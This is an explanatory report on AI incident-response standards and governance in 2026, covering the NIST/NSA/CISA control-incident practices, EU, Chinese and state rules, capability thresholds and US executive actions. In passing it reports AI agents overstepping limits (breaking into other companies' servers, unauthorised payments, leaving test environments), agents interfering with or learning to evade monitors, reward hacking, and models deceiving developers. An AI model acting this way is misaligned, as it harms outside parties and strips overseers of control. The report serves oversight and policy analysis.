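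This reply is largely convincing for jobs. A standards committee has no authority to decide how many accountants a country should employ, and a rule against products that save labour would have prohibited most useful machines. Benefits and retraining help a person who loses work whether the cause was AI, interest rates or poor management, so a government can act before the dispute over causes is settled. The main weakness is timing, because the usual warning signs may appear late if employers simply stop hiring, and a retraining programme takes years to build.

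The reply is less convincing for shared suppliers and cyberattacks, where the total risk depends partly on technical choices that a standard can specify. A bank can record which model each of its agents runs on, test whether it can switch to another, and practise restoring its systems from scratch. Financial supervisors need those records to find out whether, say, fifty banks depend on the same model, and a common format would help.

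## How does a risk become a standard?

Even a modest standard, such as a common format for recording which AI models a bank uses, needs someone to write it and a reason for firms to follow it. The ten practices that NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 16 October 2026 are a useful example, because most of the steps in the fifteen months from the first official concern to the final text are public.

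### From the Action Plan to a workshop

In the July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for planning for AI system failures so that they would do as little damage as possible to critical services. It told NIST to work with industry to add AI to the standards, frameworks and equipment that incident response teams already use. The plan calls such a failure an "eventuality", so officials were dealing with a long-term risk when the work began.

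NIST held a workshop on 14 May 2026. More than 400 people took part, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The opening talk, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), divided AI incidents into attacks on an AI system, such as the theft of a model, and harm from an AI system's misuse or malfunction. The second category was very broad, with examples ranging from help with a bioweapon to a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions. NIST's published agenda also lists a panel on who is responsible for what when AI agents cause incidents. One panellist came from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into two months later.

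The October document covers only a small part of this subject, namely agents that depart from their instructions, chiefly while developers are training or evaluating them. That summer's agent breaches probably explain the choice. This topic was also easier to address, since few companies train such agents and NIST could consult them through its consortium. ExecutiveGov reported that members of the consortium's Task Group 8, which deals with agent capabilities, monitoring and containment, gave feedback.

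NIST plans to address other kinds of incident later, when it updates SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. It may split the guide into a part on attacks and a part on misuse and malfunction. MeriTalk noted that the road map sets no deadlines. The workshop report came out on 2 November, according to NIST's *News & Updates*, 17 days after the practices.

### Control incidents and near-misses

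In the document, the agencies define a *control incident* as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's rules, controls or security measures. The measures in question are those that define the agent's task or keep humans in charge of it. A *near-miss* is an event that stopped short of this but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. (The official terms begin with "SI", following the September executive order.)

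According to an analysis in The National Law Review, a control incident originates in an AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident, as legally defined, targets a computer system or its data. One event can be both, as when an AI agent breaks into another company's servers. But a control incident need not involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised movements of physical machinery.

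An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. If an attacker hides commands in an email and the agent follows them, the agencies consider the action instructed and therefore treat it as an ordinary attack. The distinction matters because investigators look for the attacker after an attack, but after a control incident they need to find out why the model behaved as it did.

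Responders often can't tell a control incident from a hijacking at the start, as Hugging Face found, so they have to contain the damage before they classify the incident. Anyone who estimates risk from counts of control incidents will also need to count hijackings, which may do just as much damage.

"Significant" is vague too. The agent that sent twenty queries to an outside chatbot did almost no harm, so one company might record that as an incident, another as a near-miss, and a third not at all. Counts from different companies will be hard to compare until someone sets a clearer threshold.

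### What the practices are for

The agencies group the ten practices into five stages, two of which concern preparation. Operators should limit what an agent can reach and assume that agents will frequently find mistakes in the containment. They should also organise staff, drills and outside auditors in advance, and senior leaders should accept the risk before a run begins.

Two more practices concern detection. The first is to watch for unexpected activity, and the second is to check that the monitoring works and that agents cannot interfere with it. The second has no close equivalent for fire alarms, because the hazard they detect cannot deliberately interfere with them.

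In the response stage, operators preserve evidence and stop the activity. They should also pause similar agents, since copies of one model may share the same fault. The one recovery practice is to confirm, before restarting, that containment works, and in particular that the strengthened controls would have caught the original incident. The last three practices cover telling the affected parties, the government and the public.

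Recovering from an incident during training poses a problem that ordinary cybersecurity does not have, because the developer's response can change what the model learns. If a developer penalises a model each time monitors catch it leaving its test environment, the model might learn to stay inside, or it might learn to leave in ways the monitors miss. The agencies therefore recommend recovery procedures that neither reinforce the unwanted behaviour nor make it harder to detect later. They do not prescribe a method, and researchers have not settled on one.

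The document takes most of its structure from existing guidance. It builds on the third revision of SP 800-61 and refers to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, so a security team can fit the new practices into its existing procedures. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, told the workshop that SP 800-61 dates from 2004 and was revised in 2012 and 2025.

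Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) argues in its own incident guide that older frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately address AI systems whose reasons nobody can observe and whose behaviour nobody can control. Investigators also have trouble reproducing an incident, because an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. This helps explain why the October practices include preserving the model and its environment as well as the logs. A drawback is that these records may contain customers' private data.

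### Voluntary guidance and its victims

The practices are voluntary, and the agencies state that they are not legal or compliance guidance. The National Law Review's contributors still expect the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company took reasonable care, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

If an agent escaped from a test and damaged a hospital's records, the hospital's lawyers could ask why the developer had not tested its shutdown procedure when three federal agencies recommended doing so. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that a mainstream security company could face lawsuits if it made mistakes similar to those in the summer's breaches. The prediction about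 courts is plausible but untested. One of the article's contributors belongs to NIST's consortium.

Congress could also make part of the guidance compulsory. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's big AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. For now, companies must follow existing laws on reporting cybersecurity incidents, but the agencies ask them to share information on control incidents and near-misses voluntarily.

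The sharpest criticism of the NIST document concerns outsiders. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. In about half, the actions reached an outside party. None of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so the document was not written for them.

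Late notification makes this worse. By the Mitiga executive's count, OpenAI told Australia about the breach of its health portal 84 days after it happened. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, which would leave six days to save the evidence. Under the practices, developers should notify victims, but there is no common deadline.

Mitiga sells security services, so its executive has an interest in finding gaps, but this gap is real and other guidance only partly fills it. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the security agencies of the United States, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published advice in spring 2026 for organisations that use AI agents. The agencies recommend introducing agents gradually and having humans oversee them. This helps a power company that uses its own agents, but not one that somebody else's agent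 has broken into.

### International consensus standards

NIST and its partners could publish the practices as soon as the three agencies agreed, but an international standard needs the agreement of many countries. The main committee for AI is SC 42, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up in 2017. National standards bodies send experts, who write a draft and revise it through rounds of comment. Each participating country then has one vote at the main ballot. To pass, a draft needs two-thirds of those countries to vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes to be against it. ISO's usual schedule allows three years.

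SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets the same requirements for how an organisation manages AI, whether that organisation is a bank or a frontier developer. The organisation must have a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and correct problems. Auditors can certify that a company does these things, but not that its models are safe, because the company chooses how much risk to accept.

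The standards are this general partly because countries that disagree about which AI risks matter most can still agree that firms should write their risks down. The need for agreement also makes the process hard for any one government to direct. The task list that NIST publishes for CAISI includes helping to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards", but the United States has one vote, the same as Singapore. Its influence depends on supplying good drafts and enough experts to defend them, which is the purpose of NIST's "zero drafts".

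It isn't yet clear how to tell whether such standards work. A 2026 report for NIST only sketches a possible approach to judging whether an AI standard promotes innovation, minimises harm and builds trust.

### Europe's two routes

The EU gives some standards more legal weight. Companies that follow a *harmonised standard*, a type of European standard, are presumed to comply with EU law. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025.

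In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules and gave the missing standards as a reason. Regulation 2026/1744 later revised the schedule for several of those duties. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), the Act's operation still depended on the completion of technical standards in mid-August 2026.

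The most capable general-purpose models have a separate route, the Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it in about ten months with comments from hundreds of participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the last applies only to models with systemic risk as the EU defines it.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must meet their duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign. A developer that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses, as Meta did, must show this another way. From August 2026, the Act allows fines on these developers of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

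The Code has more exact reporting rules than the American practices do. A signatory has two days to make a first report if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harms. The Code is much less exact about how dangerous a model may be, since each developer defines its own risk tiers and explains why the risk is acceptable.

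So in Europe the slow, formal route mainly handles present harms, such as biased hiring tools, while the quicker route handles most long-term risks. This makes some sense, since the methods for testing a hiring tool change less from year to year. But the Code lacks the technical detail of a finished standard, and under the Act it is a stopgap until harmonised standards for these models exist.

### China's numerical standards

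TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, writes both mandatory and recommended national standards. It can also issue a technical document first and turn it into a national standard later. It did this for generative AI services, issuing a technical document in February 2024 and then a recommended standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. A mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025.

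The 2024 document required providers to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% had to be acceptable. They also had to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. Chinese regulators can consider such results when a company registers a service, so a "recommended" standard can be hard to ignore.

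A sample of 1,000 answers is large enough for this purpose, since the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points if 90% of them pass. But the 90% rule also permits 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which would be far too many if they were working instructions for making a nerve agent. Precise pass rates suit frequent harms that testers can count. For loss of control, TC260's safety framework contains principles and recommended measures, but no rule comparable to the 90% pass rate.

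### State laws

In the United States, most binding duties on frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to explain in it how they use national standards, international standards and industry best practices. A company need not adopt the October practices, but its framework would look weak if it did not address them. Voluntary federal guidance can therefore influence a document that state law requires.

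California also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition is much narrower than the federal one. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, although a separate provision covers models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, the break-in at Hugging Face would be a control incident under the voluntary practices, but developers would probably not have to report it as loss of control under California's binding law.

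New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because there is no detailed technical standard, auditors will depend heavily on frameworks that the companies wrote themselves, and a developer that commits to little will find it easy to comply.

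| Route | Status | Legal force | Most specific part |
|---|---|---|---|
| US incident practices | Published October 2026 | Voluntary | Definitions of incident and near-miss |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published December 2023 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Management processes that auditors can certify |
| European harmonised standards | Incomplete in August 2026 | Optional, with a presumption of compliance | Requirements for high-risk systems |
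| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | Optional way to show compliance with binding duties | Reports within 2 to 15 days |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | In force since November 2025 | Recommended, with regulatory weight | Tests of training data and answers |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Binding | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Binding | Reports within 72 hours |

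### How specific are national standards?

Prabhakar and colleagues designed a method for comparing national policies that separates legal force from detail. For each of seven countries and the EU, they score the whole set of official documents and tie every score to a particular provision. They separate force from detail because voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a binding law does, while a law can create a duty and leave its content to later rules. The October practices and SB 53 fit that description well. The method assesses only what governments have written down, so a high score would not show that companies comply.

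The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) found that many countries have little in place to apply even a well-written standard. It assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near-misses.

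Researchers in Beijing led the writing, and contributors included large Chinese AI companies and academics from Britain and elsewhere. The broad finding is still believable because American and European texts have the same gap. A government can create an institute with one announcement, but a reporting system needs definitions, deadlines, protected channels and staff who read the reports.

### Which models should a standard cover?

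Most of these texts apply only to the most capable models, so their authors need a way to identify them. A *compute threshold* uses the number of calculations in training. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) that are active for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens needs about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

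A developer can make this calculation before training starts. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued in 2024 that the thresholds were a sensible first filter, because the leading language models had consistently used the most compute and smaller companies would avoid needless paperwork. Models above the threshold would then be tested for dangerous abilities. The article did not propose using compute alone to decide whether a company could release a model.

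New evidence weakens the first part of that argument. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many had used far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Some of those models were among the most capable in the world when they were released. Under SB 53's wording, a model below that threshold is not a "frontier model", even if it is very good at attacking networks.

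The practical effect may be smaller than this suggests. A developer with even one model above 10²⁶ operations still has duties in California, and Anthropic publishes a safety framework anyway. The EU's lower threshold covers more models, and the Commission can designate models below it. But the problem will grow if training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a model that required 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026.

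Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using *pretraining loss* instead, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. A lower loss is better. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that, under this proposal, developers would adopt common limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the disclosure but objected that the scores are hard to compare between companies because they use different training data and split text into tokens differently.

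Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss does not register *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. IT之家 gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
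| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warned that limiting only pretraining could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score. Kaplan's company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, but the loss figures that support his point are OpenAI's own.

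A capability threshold is closer to what governments worry about, but it depends on a test that works, and developers can run that test only once they have a model. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. A legal threshold of 24 hours would have fallen inside that interval.

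Kaplan would combine general benchmarks with tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and outside auditors who work inside the company. Legislators will probably need to combine measures too. Compute or the developer's revenue can determine which companies must run tests, and the results can determine which models need stronger safeguards. Compute should only be used to bring models into scope, because a rule that also exempted low-compute models would have exempted many of the best models of 2026.

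### Drafting time and the pace of AI

Even a well-chosen threshold can go out of date while a standard is being drafted. METR estimated in its November 2026 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gave the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

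At twice the earlier pace, the five months between NIST's workshop and the October practices bring as much progress as ten months did before. According to NIST's *Incident Response* page, the latest revision of SP 800-61 took exactly a year to go from public draft to final version. A year now would bring two years of progress at the earlier pace. A three-year ISO project would span six years of such progress, or about four to nine across METR's range.

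These conversions are rough because METR studied only one company, Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence, and the pace may change again within three years. Thezvi also pointed out that the acceleration is clearer when internal models are included, so a committee that looks only at released products will tend to notice it late.

The assessment also raised a question about the capability threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress in Anthropic's safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence and thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A threshold that a company can meet by forecast gives earlier warning than one based on test scores, but is harder for outsiders to check.

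Some parts of a standard go out of date faster than others. Advice to keep evidence, or to confirm containment before a restart, should stay useful for several generations of models, but a list of benchmarks or a training compute threshold such as 10²⁶ operations may be outdated within one. Standards bodies could put the lasting advice in the main text and the benchmarks and thresholds in an annex that a smaller group can revise every few months. California has taken a step in this direction by requiring a state agency to recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027.

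Quicker methods also have drawbacks, because a committee that takes three years hears from more countries and from more people who dislike the draft. Even the early stages of developing a standard take time. CAISI held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after release, and the resulting NIST (2026) report, published in March, mainly organises the open questions for further research.

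### Post-quantum cryptography

NIST has written standards well ahead of a threat before. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. No such computer existed when NIST invited cryptographers to submit replacements in December 2016. In August 2024 it published the first three resulting standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for digital signatures.

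There was a clear reason to start early. An attacker can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. If X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years it takes to change systems, and Z is the number of years until the computer arrives, then the data is at risk whenever

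X + Y > Z.

If a hospital system takes 8 years to replace its encryption, and medical records must stay private for 15 years, the last records protected by the old encryption must stay private until 23 years from now. If a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 20 years, those records will be at risk, so the hospital should have started the replacement three years ago.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers about *lattices*, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on. An internal Claude model had found the results. The main one is a faster quantum method for certain problems on lattices with extra structure. Its running time is "quasi-polynomial", which grows much more slowly than exponential time. For a problem of size 1,024, an exponential method might need 2¹⁰²⁴ steps and a quasi-polynomial one 2¹⁰⁰, which is still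 far more than any computer could carry out.

*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the ML-KEM or ML-DSA standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

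In the same week, US officials urged a faster switch from the older cryptography now in use because of unpublished discoveries about it, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined the call, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Organisations could act on the call because replacements already existed. NIST had also published a report on the transition, IR 8547, on 27 October. If NIST had waited for proof of a working attack before inviting designs in 2016, it might have had no replacements to offer.

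The comparison with AI fails in three ways. Cryptographers learned from Shor's algorithm exactly what a quantum computer could do and which mathematical problems to avoid, but nobody has a similar description of how an AI system might escape control. Engineers can check an implementation of ML-KEM by running it on known inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct ones, whereas a model that passes a safety test may behave differently outside it. Finally, a bank can replace one encryption method with another and carry on as before, but AISI has found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable AI systems, so a standard has no proven replacement to require.

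NIST also had almost eight years, during which cryptographers around the world openly attacked the candidates. One candidate, SIKE, reached the fourth round of the competition before two researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. AI developers can't invite the public to attack every safeguard in the same way, because a successful attack might also work on models people are already using.

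NIST's practice of keeping backups could transfer to AI more easily. SLH-DSA does not depend on lattices, and in 2025 NIST chose another non-lattice method, HQC, as a backup for ML-KEM. If someone breaks the lattice standards, users will be able to switch to these methods. An AI standard could likewise require at least two safeguards that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, such as a monitor built on a different company's model and a physical switch that no software can operate.

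## Which institutions do this work, and what power do they have?

A rule requiring two independent safeguards would need someone to check that both work and someone with the power to act if they don't. In most countries, different institutions have these roles. The institutes with the best testers depend on developers' goodwill for access to models, and the officials who can block a model don't have to consider the institutes' findings. The main exception is the European Union, where the European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand access to a model, restrict it, or order its withdrawal from the market.

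### Four bodies compared

CAISI has no statutory basis. A commerce secretary set its tasks in 2025, and another could change them just as easily. According to NIST, CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models before release. On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

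Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is one year's share of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The article also reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Without the loan, AISI would have nearly nine times as much money as CAISI.

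CAISI makes up for some of this by borrowing expertise. It chairs the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose founding members included the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the National Institutes of Health and ten Department of Energy laboratories, according to NIST. A weapons laboratory can tell whether a model has described part of a nuclear weapon correctly, which a computer scientist probably can't. The members jointly develop tests and carry out *red-teaming*, in which specialists try to make a system do harm.

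No statute establishes AISI either. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it in June 2025 as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can redirect it, as they did when they told it to leave work on bias to others. The government's spending review that month gave it £240 million, and Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ* puts its annual budget at about £66 million. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, which is half the size of the 2025 settlement and roughly ten times CAISI's funding for a year.

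The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security. The unit will probably need new legislation to compel a developer to hand over its logs.

AISI's influence comes partly from its people. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer reported that the institute gives its findings to regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. This influence can be considerable, but it lasts only as long as the people in office want the advice.

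The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and test results from developers. If these don't settle whether a developer complies, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, as the Act defines it, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the market. A developer that refuses access risks a fine, which could reach €600 million for a company with €20 billion in worldwide sales. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

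These powers cover only the EU market. Anthropic gave nobody outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1 at launch, so the AI Act probably did not apply to that model. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on promoting European AI rather than on enforcement.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya. Its name now refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. Members test the same model in parallel and compare their methods, which helps explain why two institutes can get different scores. The network can't require anything of developers or its own members.

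| | CAISI | AISI | EU AI Office | International network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce secretary's decision | Ministers' decision | AI Act | Agreement between members |
| Money | About $15 million this year | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget | Members fund their own work |
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 100 technical specialists | More than 125 in 2025, not all on enforcement | Members' staff |
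| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, exposed to US policy | Can demand it for models on the EU market | Through members |
| Freedom to publish | Restricted since June 2026 | Publishes regularly | Must protect trade secrets | Joint reports |
| Power to compel | None | None | Information, access, changes, withdrawal, fines | None |

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

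The White House nearly issued the order in May. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had invited AI executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it after an overnight campaign by Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. Some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines. President Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the race with China. He signed a revised version on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

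Section 1 sets out a policy of promoting innovation and security by working with industry. Section 2, on defence, gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. It also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry, so that companies searching for software flaws don't duplicate one another's work and the most urgent fixes go out first. These duties, the firmest in the order, fall on agencies rather than AI developers.

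Section 3(a) directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department and NIST advise on the design, and the order does not mention CAISI. CAISI chairs the TRAINS taskforce and the NSA is a member, so the order more or less reverses their positions.

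Section 3(b) directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer may ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The government's access lasts for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners. If the government had the full 30 days and the partners then had the model for two weeks, the government would first see it 44 days before the public did. A developer that offered only three days would also be within the terms.

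Section 3(c) rules out reading anything in Section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. That limit applies only to "this section", so it does not affect agencies' powers under other laws.

Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Section 5 states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not rely on it to contest a designation.

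Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that only half of the scheme is voluntary. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), Koopman pointed out that a developer can decline to hand over its model but can't decline the label, which the NSA assigns using a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The label has no direct legal effect under the order, but it could affect the developer's business if customers or insurers learned of it. A developer that doesn't know the threshold also can't tell how close its next model is to reaching it.

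Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* made a related complaint about leaving the final decision to the NSA's director under secret criteria. There is good reason to keep the test tasks secret, because they may reveal how to attack real systems. Publishing a general description of the threshold seems less likely to help an attacker.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

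Legal commentators at Just Security argued that the administration could not have imposed licensing without a new law or an existing statutory power, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used an existing power to restrict two models.

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and to Claude Fable 5, which was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Export controls usually apply to goods and technology that leave the country, but they can also cover giving technology to a foreigner who is inside it. The government barred Anthropic from releasing the models to any foreign national. The models became unavailable to everyone, probably because it is hard to check the citizenship of people who use a public chatbot.

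A report from Amazon about a jailbreak apparently triggered the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold and came after customers had started using the model. The administration could reply that its testing framework was not due until August and that an emergency power is most useful when a danger appears after release, but neither point explains why it had to decide without publishing a reason.

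CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed its head, Chris Fall, on the model's capabilities. But Transformer's account of the institute concluded that these evaluations had little influence. It attributed the outcome to a contest between Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The account relies heavily on unnamed sources, and test results can affect a decision without any public record of it. Still, no one involved was legally required to wait for CAISI's findings or to explain departing from them.

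*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that the administration lifted the controls around the start of July. By then it had also asked OpenAI, a competitor, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these events as one system. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, argues that OpenAI agreed to the request after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and that a programme isn't voluntary if the government punishes companies for staying out. It also warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back a model made by a competitor of a company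 the president's family has invested in. It doesn't claim that either has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

A 12-day delay that a company accepts works like a licence in practice, though not in law, if every developer expects that refusing will bring export controls. The concern isn't only partisan. On the day Trump signed the order, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute wrote of the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and predicted that officials would use such orders to gain control over other aspects of AI, including content.

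Export controls are a powerful tool for this purpose because courts have limited power to review them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A developer could still bring a constitutional claim, but that might take months, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one in dispute.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

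In the same month, CAISI lost much of its public role. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. Some officials resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI and other companies lobbied to preserve CAISI's power.

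There had been earlier signs. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as head of CAISI. In May the announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Reuters could not find out why at the time, but the later reporting attributes the deletion to White House instructions.

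Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser about the halt. In the letter, which the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released on 30 June, he argued that publishing CAISI's research helps American developers and benchmark designers. The argument is useful because it doesn't depend on distrusting the administration. A company that tests its own model can still learn from a government report on someone else's model.

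The halt was partial. CAISI still published its assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and it still issues guidance, such as the October practices on control incidents. If CAISI publishes weaknesses in foreign models but not in American ones, readers can't compare them, and the published findings will look like trade policy even if they are accurate.

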